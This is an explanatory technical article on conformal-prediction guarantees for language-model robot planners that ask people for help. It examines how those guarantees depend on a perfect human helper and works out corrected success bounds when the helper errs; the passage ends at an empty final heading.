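# What success guarantees for robots that ask for help assume about the human helper

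## How does a robot that asks for help get a success guarantee?

Some robots use a large language model to decide how to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. These instructions are often ambiguous, and the model can confidently misinterpret them. One remedy is to let the robot ask a person when it is unsure. Since 2023, several research groups have added a mathematical guarantee to this approach. The user picks a level, say 85%, and the robot completes at least that share of its tasks correctly. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to turn a model's scores into lists of options that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. The robot acts if the list holds one option and asks for help if it holds several.

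The first planner of this kind was KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Later planners have kept most of its method. In the paper's example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". A plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The person means the plastic one, but the instruction doesn't rule out the metal one, which could wreck the microwave or start a fire.

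### Scoring the options

KnowNo first has a language model write four candidate next steps. The prompt contains a description of what the robot sees, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order, and asks the model which letter is correct. Each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter.

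The method uses the model's probabilities for letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, so a long correct plan may score below a short wrong one. When Ren and colleagues tried sentence probabilities instead, the lists grew longer and the robot asked for help more often in all three of their simulated settings.

Letter scores still can't be read as probabilities, because an option the model scores at 0.9 may be correct much less than nine times in ten. Conformal prediction accounts for this by measuring, on cases where the answer is known, how low the correct option's score tends to fall.

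### A calibration by hand

Those cases form a calibration set of N situations, each with its correct option marked. Ren and colleagues used 400 per experiment, and labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct option, so a high number means the model did badly.

The user also chooses an error level ε, the largest permitted probability that the correct option is missing from the list. The threshold is the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N quantile of the nonconformity scores. This is the score at position (N+1)(1−ε), rounded up, when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest.

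Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and ε is 0.15. The sorted scores, invented for the purpose, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83 and 0.95. Since 20 × 0.85 = 17, the threshold is the seventeenth score, 0.70. An option passes if its own nonconformity score is at most 0.70, which is to say if the model gives it at least 0.30. The options that pass make up the prediction set. For the bowl, again with invented scores, it might come out like this:

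| Option | Model's score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.08 | no |
| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.04 | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | no |

Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl the person wants. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl, the model might have given the first option 0.93, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. If the model had no basis for favoring any option, it might give each one 0.20. No option would pass, leaving the set empty, and the robot would still ask, because KnowNo's rule is to ask unless the set contains exactly one option.

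Using the seventeenth score as the cutoff gives the correct option a 15% chance of dropping off the list. Suppose we add the new case's nonconformity score to the other 19, using its correct option even though nobody has marked it yet. If all 20 cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to land at any of the 20 ranks (leaving ties aside). The correct option drops off only when the new score is larger than the seventeenth calibration score, which puts it at rank 18, 19 or 20, a chance of 3 in 20. The "+1" in the formula accounts for the new case.

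### What coverage does and does not promise

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct option. By the ranking argument, coverage is at least 1−ε. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits this theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders. If no scores are tied, coverage exceeds 1−ε by at most 1/(N+1).

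The guarantee doesn't depend on having a good model. A bad model gives low scores to correct options, which loosens the threshold and makes the lists longer. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced their usual model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. The robot still met the target but asked for help more often. If a model's scores were true probabilities, no other method with the same coverage would produce shorter lists on average. But shorter lists don't always mean fewer questions, since a robot that cuts its list from four options to two still has to ask. Ren and colleagues list fewer interventions as a goal for future work.

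The argument requires the sequence of cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling it in any way leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Calibrating a robot on requests in an office kitchen and then moving it to a family home would normally break this condition, because the new requests come from a different source.

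Coverage is also an average over tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. If the lists always include the correct answer for the large group and never do for the small one, coverage is still 90%, which meets a 90% target. Similarly, a kitchen robot could meet an 85% target even if most of its misses were on instructions involving the microwave.

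The 85% in the worked example is also an average over calibration sets. It is the coverage one would get by drawing a fresh set of 19 cases for every new task, but an actual robot gets one set and keeps it. The robot's coverage over all future tasks may therefore be above or below 85%, and with only 19 cases it can be well below. Under the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give, long-run coverage follows a Beta(17, 3) distribution, which has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Roughly one set in nine leaves the robot with coverage under 75%.

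KnowNo deals with this by using more cases and a stricter setting. With N = 400, Ren and colleagues tighten the calibration until the calibration set actually drawn reaches the target with probability 1−δ, where δ = 0.01. For a target of 85%, the same formula implies calibrating at about 89%. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo's guarantee as marginal, meaning that it is an average of this kind. That is accurate for tasks but omits the stronger promise about the calibration set. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, exchangeability alone is not enough for this promise, and the cases must be independent draws from one distribution.

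### Tasks with several steps

Most useful tasks take more than one decision. In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm sorts three toy food items onto two plates according to a person's preferences. Moving the first item changes what is on the table, so the second decision depends on the first. The steps within a task are therefore not independent draws, so the ranking argument doesn't apply to them one by one. Even if it did, the result would be weak. With 85% coverage at each of three steps, the misses could fall on different tasks, and all three lists could be right in as few as 55% of tasks.

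Treating the whole task as a single case solves this problem. Each calibration case is a full sequence of situations with the correct option marked at every step, and its score is the lowest score the model gave to any of those correct options. If the model gave them 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the sequence scores 0.35 and its nonconformity score is 0.65. The threshold comes from the N sequence scores as before, and the robot applies the same threshold at every step.

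The correct option's lowest score across the steps meets the threshold exactly when its score at every step does. This happens with probability at least 1−ε, and the correct option is then on the list at every step. The robot doesn't need to look ahead, since each list depends only on the current scores and a threshold fixed beforehand. But because the threshold is based on the steps where the model scores the correct option lowest, lists at the easy steps will tend to be longer than they would be if those steps had their own threshold.

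Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would accept either a Coke or a Sprite. Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option with the highest score, so the guarantee covers that option but not necessarily the others. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), which applies sequence-level calibration to steering learned robot control policies, uses the lowest-scoring acceptable option instead, so that the list contains every acceptable option.

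*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) still uses the lowest-score method and the same rule for acting or asking, but it changes the language model. It fine-tunes the model with a penalty on wrong options that pass the threshold alongside the correct one, which shortens the lists of options. It then calibrates in the same way as KnowNo.

Each step in a calibration sequence presents the situation the robot would face after doing all the earlier steps correctly. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes this procedure explicitly for translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and in what order. At each step, whoever builds the calibration set selects the correct response, or types it in if the model failed to produce it, and the next prompt builds on that response. A calibration set made this way contains no examples of what happens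 after a mistake.

Ren and colleagues recognise that a wrong action can carry the robot into situations unlike any in the calibration set. Their proof handles this by going through what can happen at a given step:

- The list holds only the correct option, and the robot does it.
- The list holds the correct option among others, and the robot does it with a person's help.
- The list lacks the correct option. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens at any point in a task.

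As long as one of the first two cases applies, the robot stays on the path that the calibration sequences followed. Once the correct option is missing, the task already counts as a failure in the proof, so unfamiliar situations later on don't affect the bound.

### From the list to the task

The ranking argument covers only whether the correct option is on a list, but Ren and colleagues state a bound on the task completion rate. For single-step tasks, they connect the two in one sentence by stating that "under the assumption of accurate human help" the robot fails only when the correct option is missing. From here on, "the helper" means the person who answers the robot's requests, whether or not that person gave the instruction, and "the success bound" means the guaranteed minimum share of tasks completed correctly. The success bound equals 1−ε if the helper is perfect.

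A robot can have the correct option on its list and still fail the task because a physical action fails. Coverage does not count such failures, for example when a gripper drops the bowl. In the kitchen experiment, with a target of 85%, KnowNo arrived at a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the physical actions, which succeeded about 86% of the time. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extend the approach to teams of robots in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, and state that their guarantee holds "assuming successful plan execution".

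The answer to the robot's question doesn't affect whether a case counts as covered. In the microwave example, the prediction set contains the plastic bowl and the metal bowl. Because the correct option is in the set, the case counts as covered whichever bowl ends up in the microwave.

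## What must the human do for the guarantee to hold?

Coverage leads to task success only because the proofs assume a reliable helper. Ren and colleagues represent this helper as a mathematical function that selects one option from the prediction set for the robot. The function can stand for a person "or any other supervisor agent". Unlike a person, it always gives the same answer to the same question, and it does so before anything else happens.

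A function that always picked the metal bowl would fit this description too, so Ren and colleagues add a rule that the helper must choose the correct option if it is on the list and halt the robot if it is not.

The robot's success depends heavily on this rule. In the food-sorting experiment, which had a success target of 75%, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of tasks. It reached a correct plan in 76% of tasks, compared with 41% when it always took the highest-scoring option and never asked.

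### Eight requirements

Ren and colleagues state the first four requirements in the table below. The other four follow from the way they set up the problem. A "wrong action" here is one the robot carries out that is incorrect for the task.

| The helper must | If not, does the success bound fall? | Does the risk of a wrong action rise? |
|---|---|---|
| pick the correct option when it is on the list | yes | yes |
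| halt the robot when it is not | no | yes |
| supply the action when the correct answer is "an option not listed here" | yes | only if the helper supplies a wrong one |
| pick the model's highest-ranked option when several are acceptable | yes, in tasks with several steps | not at that step, but possibly later |
| answer before the situation changes | yes | only if the robot acts on an outdated answer |
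| mean by "correct" what the calibration labels meant | yes | yes |
| be understood, if the reply is free text | yes | yes |
| answer as reliably after many questions as after one | yes | yes |

The human must pick the correct option from the robot's list. A wrong pick makes the task fail even though the correct option was listed, and the damage depends on what else is on the list. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) has the language model consult stored examples of reasoning before it scores the options. The paper also proposes measuring how often the lists include a potentially unsafe option. Two planners that list the correct option equally often can differ on this measure, and a careless answer is more dangerous with the planner that lists unsafe options more often.

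The questions also vary in difficulty. With KnowNo, the person mostly answers questions about things they already know, such as which bowl they meant. With S-ATLAS, the planner for robot teams by Wang and colleagues, the person chooses the next action for one robot in a longer joint plan. In one mission, the robots have to bring a water bottle from a closed fridge to the sink. The options for the first robot included "go to the water bottle" and "go to the fridge". Someone who knows what they want done could still overlook the closed door and choose badly.

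**Supplying a missing action.** If none of the four plans the model writes is right, the correct label is "an option not listed here". The case counts as covered when that label is on the list, but the helper then has to say what the robot should do. Coverage can therefore be high even when the model rarely writes a correct plan. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four candidate actions for a whole team, at least one was valid at 95% of planning steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. With ten robots, a person would have had to supply the action at four out of five steps. S-ATLAS avoids this problem by scoring every action on a fixed menu, which had 28 entries in the experiments.

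KnowNo's algorithm, as written, has the robot execute the option whenever the list holds exactly one. But the robot can't execute "an option not listed here", so presumably it also has to ask when that is the only option on the list.

**Choosing among acceptable options.** Ren and colleagues present the options in order of the model's score and ask the person to take the highest-ranked one that is acceptable. A person who would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite must take the Coke if the model ranks it higher. S-ATLAS has the same rule, so its robots must show the user the scores. Any acceptable choice completes a single-step task, but in a longer task, an acceptable choice that is ranked lower takes the robot off the sequence that the calibration covered.

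**Answering in time.** KnowNo's algorithm doesn't account for how long the human takes to answer. The robot asks, gets an answer and moves on to the next step. If nobody answers, the task stays unfinished, which is harmless as long as waiting is safe. A late answer can be worse than none, because someone may have moved the plastic bowl since the robot asked.

The helper must interpret the task as the labeller did, because coverage concerns the option that the labeller would have marked as correct. In the food-sorting task, the labels assign cheese, donuts and Skittles to the plate for disliked food. A helper who likes cheese could answer honestly and still fail the task according to the labels.

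For the guarantee to hold, the system must interpret the human's answer correctly. In the proof, the helper picks from a list of options, but in practice Ren and colleagues turn the list into a question. For the food task, simple rules produce questions such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" In the kitchen, a language model writes the question. The system must then match the reply to an option, and the success bound doesn't account for mismatches. Some questions also make it hard to halt the robot. For example, a person asked whether they like peanut butter has no obvious way to say that both of the robot's plans are wrong.

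The helper must be as reliable on the hundredth question as on the first, because the proof models the helper as a function. A person can get tired or start agreeing with whatever comes first on the list.

### Halting prevents harm without adding successes

Halting is the odd entry in the table, because a helper who fails at it makes the robot more dangerous without changing the success bound. Suppose coverage is exactly 85%, so the correct option is missing in 15 of 100 tasks. Suppose also that in 6 of those tasks the list holds a single wrong option, so the robot acts without asking, and that in the other 9 it asks. This split is invented, but any split gives the same pattern.

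| Helper | Tasks completed | Tasks halted | Tasks with a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks correctly and halts when no option is correct | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| Picks correctly but never halts, and chooses the closest option instead | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Picks correctly but also halts 10 tasks by mistake | 75 | 19 | 6 |

The first two helpers complete the same number of tasks because all 15 uncovered tasks count as failures whatever the helper does. Halting changes only the kind of failure. For a robot near a microwave or a stove, the kind of failure may matter more than the success rate, yet the success bound would be the same if the helper never halted anything. The third helper makes the opposite mistake and loses successes through needless caution that prevents no harm.

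No helper in the table can prevent the 6 wrong actions that the robot takes without asking. Liang and colleagues measure this kind of error with the "overstep rate", the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong. From coverage, we know only that these cases are part of the 15%. Halting partway through a task with several steps can also cause harm, since a half-finished task may be unsafe.

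Real helpers could also do better than the helper assumed in the proof. If the plastic bowl is missing from the list, a person might say "none of those, use the plastic one", whereas the assumed helper would halt the task. A robot that could follow this correction would complete some of the 9 tasks that the first helper stopped, but the success bound does not count those completions.

### Where each paper puts the assumption

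The papers all disclose these assumptions, but some make them easier to find than others. KnowNo's formal statement of the single-step result describes the calibration and when the robot asks, but doesn't mention that the human's answers must be accurate. That condition appears in the paragraph before the statement and in the one-sentence proof after it. Ren and colleagues also write in their limitations section that the human "needs to faithfully provide help", and they suggest bringing human error into the conformal prediction framework as future work.

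In the S-ATLAS paper, the condition on people appears only inside the proof of the main theorem. In Case II, where the correct plan is covered, the robots follow it "assuming users who faithfully provide help". The abstract and the theorem include only a condition on the robots, which is successful plan execution in the abstract and error-free execution in the theorem.

The reason given in Case II is also too narrow. Wang and colleagues warn that unfaithful help may cause a distribution shift, because they built the calibration sequences from correct decisions. Such a shift is a problem for later steps, but a wrong choice at the last step also ruins the plan, even though no later steps remain for a shift to affect.

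In Wang and colleagues' problem statement for CoFineLLM, the fine-tuned planner, the system "queries a human to select the correct action" if the list contains it, and halts otherwise. The condition reads as part of the description of what the system does, rather than as a stated assumption about the human. The problem as defined therefore doesn't cover a person who selects an incorrect action.

*Introspective Planning* gives a weaker guarantee that requires less of the helper. With a guaranteed probability, the robot will either do what the user wants or ask an appropriate follow-up question. A wrong answer can't violate this guarantee, because it doesn't cover what happens after the question. The success rate reported by Liang and colleagues likewise counts a case as a success if the list includes what the user intended.

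This measure has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. If a person asks for a soda and the list contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the case counts as a success even though the robot is about to offer an option that makes no sense. The word "appropriate" therefore implies slightly more than coverage guarantees. The share of tasks where the list is right equals the share that end well if the helper is perfect (again leaving aside physical failures), but the two differ if the helper is imperfect. Readers comparing success rates across papers need to know which of the two each paper reports.

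### When asking counts as success

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) shows the gap between the two most clearly. Its system, Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering, deals with physical movements as well as instructions. A learned control policy proposes ten possible movements, and another model predicts where each would lead. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes the predicted outcomes in words and scores how well they fit the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". As in KnowNo, the robot acts if a single movement passes the threshold and asks a question in words if several options do. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks the person to take over the arm with a hand controller, and the system later uses the recorded corrections to improve the control policy.

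In that last case, the helper must be able to steer a robot arm, which KnowNo doesn't require. The case isn't rare. According to the paper's appendix, in 5 of 20 hardware test cases with clear instructions, none of the proposed movements would have put the object where the user wanted it.

The paper's theorem guarantees only that, with probability at least 1−ε, the list contains every acceptable option, provided that the descriptions match what the movements would really do. It includes no condition on the person. The paper then presents this as an assurance that the system succeeds in a fraction 1−ε of scenarios, either by executing the correct movement or by "selecting the correct resolution strategy". Under this definition, choosing the right question counts as success even before anyone answers it.

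Even this assurance is slightly stronger than the theorem, because a list can contain every acceptable option and some unnecessary ones. If a person clearly asks for the left bin and the list holds both bins, the theorem's condition is met, but the robot asks when it should have acted. If no proposed movement works and the list holds "none of the above" plus one bad movement, the robot asks a question in words when it needs someone to take the controls.

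The experiments use a stricter definition of success, under which the robot has to reach the right outcome. The results for the cup task, where the robot puts a cup into one of two bins, show how much the definition matters. These are the 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, with a coverage target of 85%:

| | Right outcome | Correctly asked for help | Wrong action | Success if asking counts | Success if only outcomes count |
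|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning from corrections | 13 | 5 | 2 | 90% | 65% |
| After learning from corrections | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 80% |

The paper reports an improvement from 65% to 80%. But by the guarantee's definition, the system got slightly worse, because it stopped asking for help and took two more wrong actions. With only 20 trials, a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

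The final success rate on the cup task, across clear and ambiguous instructions, was 85%, which the paper describes as corroborating the theorem. But the theorem doesn't bound the share of tasks with the right outcome, which is what this rate measures. On the other two tasks, inserting a block and placing a nut on a peg in simulation, the same average was about 73% and 68%. The paper calls these results slightly lower and attributes them to the difficulty of predicting movements that involve precise contact. That explanation is plausible, but both rates are well below 85% and would disappoint anyone who had read the guarantee as a promise about finished tasks.

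### From the reply to a new instruction

When the robot asks a question in words, a model rewrites the original instruction to include the person's answer. The prompt for this step, given in the appendix to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, requires the new instruction to sound as if the user had phrased it that way from the start. The system then scores all the options again using the rewritten instruction, and repeats the cycle until only one option is left.

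In one of the paper's examples, a person asks the robot to put the cup away "in the bin over there". The robot asks which bin, and the person answers, "The right one," meaning the bin on the right, but the words could also mean the correct bin. The paper's instructions for the block task include "Fasten the purple block into the right spot", which it classes as ambiguous because "right" does not specify a side. A person facing the robot might also mean their own right.

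If the model rewrites the reply vaguely, the list will probably still hold two options and the robot will ask again, which only causes a delay. A confident misreading is worse. If the model misreads the reply as "put the cup in the left bin", the left bin becomes the only option that fits, and the robot acts. The procedure has no step for the person to confirm the new wording.

The theorem offers little protection here. Options are judged against the instruction, so if the instruction names the wrong bin, a list containing only that bin has perfect coverage. The proof also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. The calibration set for each task used 80 instructions, half clear and half ambiguous, and none was a model's summary of a person's reply. A rewritten instruction may look much like a clear one, which is a reason to expect similar performance,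 but the proof doesn't cover it.

Asking a question also adds at least one round of scoring. In calibration, the system scores the options only once in each phase of a task, for example once for grasping the cup and once for placing it. Even if the theorem applied separately to the original and rewritten instructions, both sets of lists would be guaranteed to be right in only 70% of tasks when ε is 0.15.

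Scoring the options again can also help. If the correct movement was missing from the first list, a clear reply may bring it back, whereas KnowNo's helper could only have halted the robot. The overall success rate might therefore be higher or lower than 1−ε. The theorem covers the lists for the original instruction, but what happens after the person replies has to be tested experimentally. Letting the person select an option directly, for example by tapping it on a screen, would avoid the rewriting, though the robot would still depend on the person tapping the right one.

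### Who played the human in the experiments

The main evaluations were not designed to test whether real people answer well enough for these distinctions not to matter. Ren and colleagues "assume that the human faithfully provides help" in their experiments. For the tabletop simulations, they draw a goal at random, such as putting two blocks in the blue bowl, and then make the instruction vaguer, so the correct answer to any question is fixed before the robot asks it. In the food-sorting experiment, the robot arm and the toy food are real, but the person is simulated, with a fixed list of likes and dislikes.

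Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 missions in a household simulator and checked by hand whether each plan matched the correct one. With targets of 90% and 95%, 94.6% and 96.6% of the plans were correct, as expected if every request for help received the right answer. The robots asked for help with 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively.

CoFineLLM's results show most clearly how much a perfect helper can raise a success rate. Wang and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated grid world where a robot has six possible actions. Before fine-tuning, the language model did so poorly that every list of candidate actions contained all six, and the robot asked for help at every step. Yet 100% of plans still counted as correct, because the helper made every decision. After fine-tuning, 98.7% of plans were correct and the robot asked at only 9.7% of steps. It completed 49.8% of missions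 without asking, so about half still depended on at least one answer.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports tests on a physical robot that asked questions and received replies. It doesn't report how often the replies were wrong or the model misread them, so a wrong bin in its results could come from the control policy, the predicted outcomes, the scoring, the rewriting or the person.

For robots in use, Ren and colleagues imagine collecting the calibration set in the user's home, with the user stating what they want in each situation. The same person would then supply the labels and answer the robot's requests for help, so both would be more likely to reflect the same idea of "correct". The user could still make mistakes when labeling or answering.

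## How much success is lost when the helper answers wrongly?

If the helper picks the metal bowl, the task fails even though the correct option was on the robot's list. Such mistakes lower the success bound by an amount that depends on how often the robot asks and how often the answers are wrong. Ren and colleagues prove their bound only for a helper who always answers correctly. The corrected bound below comes from redoing their single-step proof without that assumption, and is not their own result.

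### One decision per task

This analysis considers a task with a single decision and ignores physical failures such as a dropped bowl. The proof already counts a task as a failure if the correct option is missing from the list, which happens in at most a share ε of tasks. An imperfect helper adds failures only when the correct option is on the list and the robot asks. The probability that both conditions hold is h.

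The helper error rate, η, is the share of wrong answers among requests where the correct option was on the list. Wrong answers therefore add hη to the failures, which gives

success rate ≥ 1 − ε − hη

Wrong picks, needless halts and correct replies that the system misreads all count towards η. Requests that nobody answers need a separate term. The helper's mistakes don't count when the correct option is missing, because those tasks have already failed. If coverage is exactly 1 − ε, the formula gives the actual success rate, so no proof could raise the bound without further assumptions about the robot or the helper.

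Papers usually report the help rate rather than h. The help rate also includes requests where the correct option is missing, so it is never smaller than h and can safely replace it in the bound. This lowers the bound by at most εη, which is 3 percentage points if ε is 15% and η is 20%.

The table applies the formula to the help rates that Ren and colleagues measured for KnowNo in 2023, all with a success target of 85%.

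| Task | Tasks in which the robot asks | Bound if η = 5% | Bound if η = 10% | Bound if η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks and bowls, unusual names for objects | 18% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Mobile robot in a kitchen | 67% | 81.7% | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Simulated blocks and bowls, vague positions | 69% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Simulated blocks and bowls, vague numbers | 79% | 81.1% | 77.1% | 69.2% |
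| Two-armed robot at a table | 92% | 80.4% | 75.8% | 66.6% |

The two-armed robot asked so often because every instruction in its test was ambiguous. For example, a person might ask for the mango without saying which side of the table they are standing on, and each arm can reach only one side. A helper who answers wrongly one time in five lowers this robot's success rate by more than 18 points, but lowers success by less than 4 points when the only difficulty is unusual wording, such as calling a bowl a "receptacle".

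When the helper is imperfect, the success bound also depends on the quality of the language model, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen task, switching to GPT-3.5 raised the help rate from 67% to 86%. If η is 20%, that increase lowers the bound from 71.6% to 67.8%.

If a robot asks about everything, its success rate can't be much better than the helper's. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated nearly this case, without conformal prediction. After a robot arm failed to find or pick up an object, a vision-language model either named the cause or asked about it, and the robot then carried out the matching repair. A scripted answerer named the true cause 80% of the time, gave a vague reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. Without help, the models did no better than always guessing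 the most common cause. When they asked, the four models with data on this were right 70% to 81% of the time.

Those figures depended on the answerer using the same words as the model's list of causes. Pathak and Krishna then gave the models the same information in more natural phrases, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers". Accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another, while the other two stayed about the same. The answerer knew as much as before, so testing the helper alone would have missed these errors. In the bound, η has to cover the whole exchange, from the robot's question to the option it carries out.

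### Several decisions per task

In a longer task, every request is another chance for a wrong answer. The first wrong answer takes the robot off the path that the calibration sequences followed, so at most one wrong answer per task occurs on that path. The share of tasks lost to the helper's errors is therefore η times the expected number of requests per task on that path, where η is now the share of those requests that the helper answers wrongly.

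Let m be the expected number of requests per task when the helper is perfect. A robot with a perfect helper stays on the path longer, so m is at least as large as the number of on-path requests that an imperfect helper receives. This gives

success rate ≥ 1 − ε − ηm

The published experiments used perfect helpers, so their help rates are the right ones for estimating m, the expected number of questions per task. The food-sorting robot had a success target of 75%, sorted three items and asked for help at 58% of steps. With one decision per item, m is 3 × 0.58, or 1.74. If the helper's error rate, η, is 5%, the bound on success falls to 66.3%. If η is 20%, it falls to 40.2%, about the same as the 41% of tasks in which the robot found a correct plan without asking anyone.

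If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong (η = 20%), the loss is between 30 and 32 points, close to the limit of 35. It would be a mistake to calculate the loss from the share of tasks with at least one request, which was 92%. That would give a loss of 18 points, which is correct only if the errors all fall in the same tasks, for example if a distracted helper gets every question wrong in one task out of five and none wrong in the others.

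Requests for help also outnumber tasks in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for robots that handle risky tasks. In 100 attempts at a fruit-cutting task, a robot planner running on GPT-4o received help in 88 attempts and made 168 requests. If 5% of the answers had been wrong, up to 8 of the 100 attempts could have failed as a result.

Even a low help rate per step can weaken the guarantee when a mission involves many decisions. In S-ATLAS, the planner for robot teams from Wang and colleagues, each robot makes a decision at every time step, so a mission with four robots and ten steps involves 40 decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that such a team asked for help with 4% of decisions at a 90% target and 8% at a 95% target, or 1.6 and 3.2 requests per mission. With η at 5%, the bounds would be 82% and 79%, so the stricter target would give the weaker guarantee.

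### After a wrong answer

A wrong answer, like a missing option, can put the robot in a situation unlike anything in its calibration set. This doesn't weaken the bound any further, because the task already counts as a failure. The damage can keep growing, but the bound only covers how often tasks fail.

Counting every wrong step as a failure is too harsh when mistakes can be undone. Someone who notices the metal bowl in the microwave before it starts can have the robot take it out. If people or robots eventually correct a share r of the wrong answers, the loss in a single-decision task falls from hη to (1 − r)hη. But the calibration set can't be used to estimate r, because its sequences contain only correct steps. Taking the bowl out is a kind of step that isn't in those sequences, so the robot may fail to list it. The robot may also have to ask more questions, and each answer could be wrong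 too. The bound still holds for tasks that go right the first time, but measuring how much recoveries add to the success rate requires tests that include mistakes.

One such test is to run whole tasks with the helper taking part and count the failures. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a robot this way. Its models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and the robot asks an expert for the next movement when its estimated error exceeds a threshold. In the paper's simulations, the expert was another control program, and the robot asked on average at between 21% and 49% of decision points, depending on the model. The multi-step bound would be nearly useless at such rates, since a task with 20 decision points would involve at least four requests. The bound would also be too pessimistic,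 because a slightly wrong movement often does no lasting harm.

When a robot can recover from mistakes, the extra work they cause may matter more than the success rate. Pathak and Krishna measure this work in retries. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong repair adds 10 for undoing it and starting over, and a question counts as 3. With their imperfect answerer, asking lowers the expected total only if the robot's own diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. A robot that is right 40% of the time can expect a total of 7.0 if it acts alone and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy, the totals are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act alone. A 5% chance of being told the wrong cause adds half a retry to the expected total for each question.

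### Choosing ε for an imperfect helper

A designer who knows η could try to recover the lost success by choosing a smaller ε. For example, keeping the failure rate at or below 15% requires ε + hη to be at most 0.15. With the kitchen robot's help rate of 67% and an η of 5%, an ε of about 11.6% seems to be enough.

But changing ε can also change h. A smaller ε loosens the score threshold, which adds options to the lists and never removes any. In a single-decision task, the robot still asks with the correct option on its list wherever it did before, and it starts asking in some cases where it used to act alone. So h may rise as ε shrinks, but it can't fall.

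The cautious solution is to assume that the robot always asks. Since h can't exceed 1, setting ε to 15% − 5% = 10% guarantees 85% success in any single-decision task. This leaves little room for missing options in longer tasks. With three decisions, the same assumption would reserve all 15 points of allowed failure for the helper's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues report how requests for help increase with the coverage target for CoFineLLM, their fine-tuned planner. The first three columns below are from their grid-world tests. The last two are calculations for a helper with an η of 20%, and are somewhat optimistic because they allow for only one request per mission.

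| Coverage target | Missions with at least one request | Correct plans with a perfect helper | Success bound if η = 20% | Estimated correct plans if η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7.8% | 97.0% | 83.4% | 95.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| 95% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| 96% | 61.7% | 99.0% | 83.7% | 86.7% |

The bound peaks at 85% and then falls. Moving from a 95% to a 96% target gains one point of coverage but adds requests to another 11.5% of missions, which is worthwhile only if η is below about 9%. Raising the target further to compensate for a poor helper would make the guarantee worse.

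The estimated share of correct plans falls at every step, from about 95% to about 87%. The fine-tuned model was already right much more often than the 85% target required, so most of the additional questions were about decisions it would have made correctly alone, and each gave the helper a chance to spoil a good plan. This pattern may not carry over to other models, because conformal prediction normally keeps coverage much closer to the target than this unless many scores are tied.

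Some targets can't be reached at any ε. Suppose the two-armed robot has a target success rate of 85% and a helper with an η of 20%. At an ε of 15%, it asked for help in 92% of tasks. The correct option could have been missing in at most 15% of tasks, so h is at least 77%. Wrong answers therefore cause failures in at least 15.4% of tasks, which is more than the 15% the target allows. A smaller ε can't lower h, and a larger ε would permit too many failures even with a perfect helper. The only ways to reach the target are to find a better helper or to reduce the number of questions by other means, such as a better model or clearer instructions.

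The theorem Liu and colleagues prove for their robot has a similar limit. It bounds the task failure rate by the expert's own failure rate plus terms for the movements the robot makes alone. A robot that hands over every decision does what the expert would do and fails just as often. If the robot is better than the expert at some decisions, it might fail less often than the expert, but it would have to ask for help less.

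Liu and colleagues also show that in longer tasks, a more cautious threshold can sometimes lead to fewer requests overall, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. They therefore run the calibration tasks separately at every threshold they consider, and correct for the higher chance of a lucky result when trying many thresholds.

### Why an average error rate misleads

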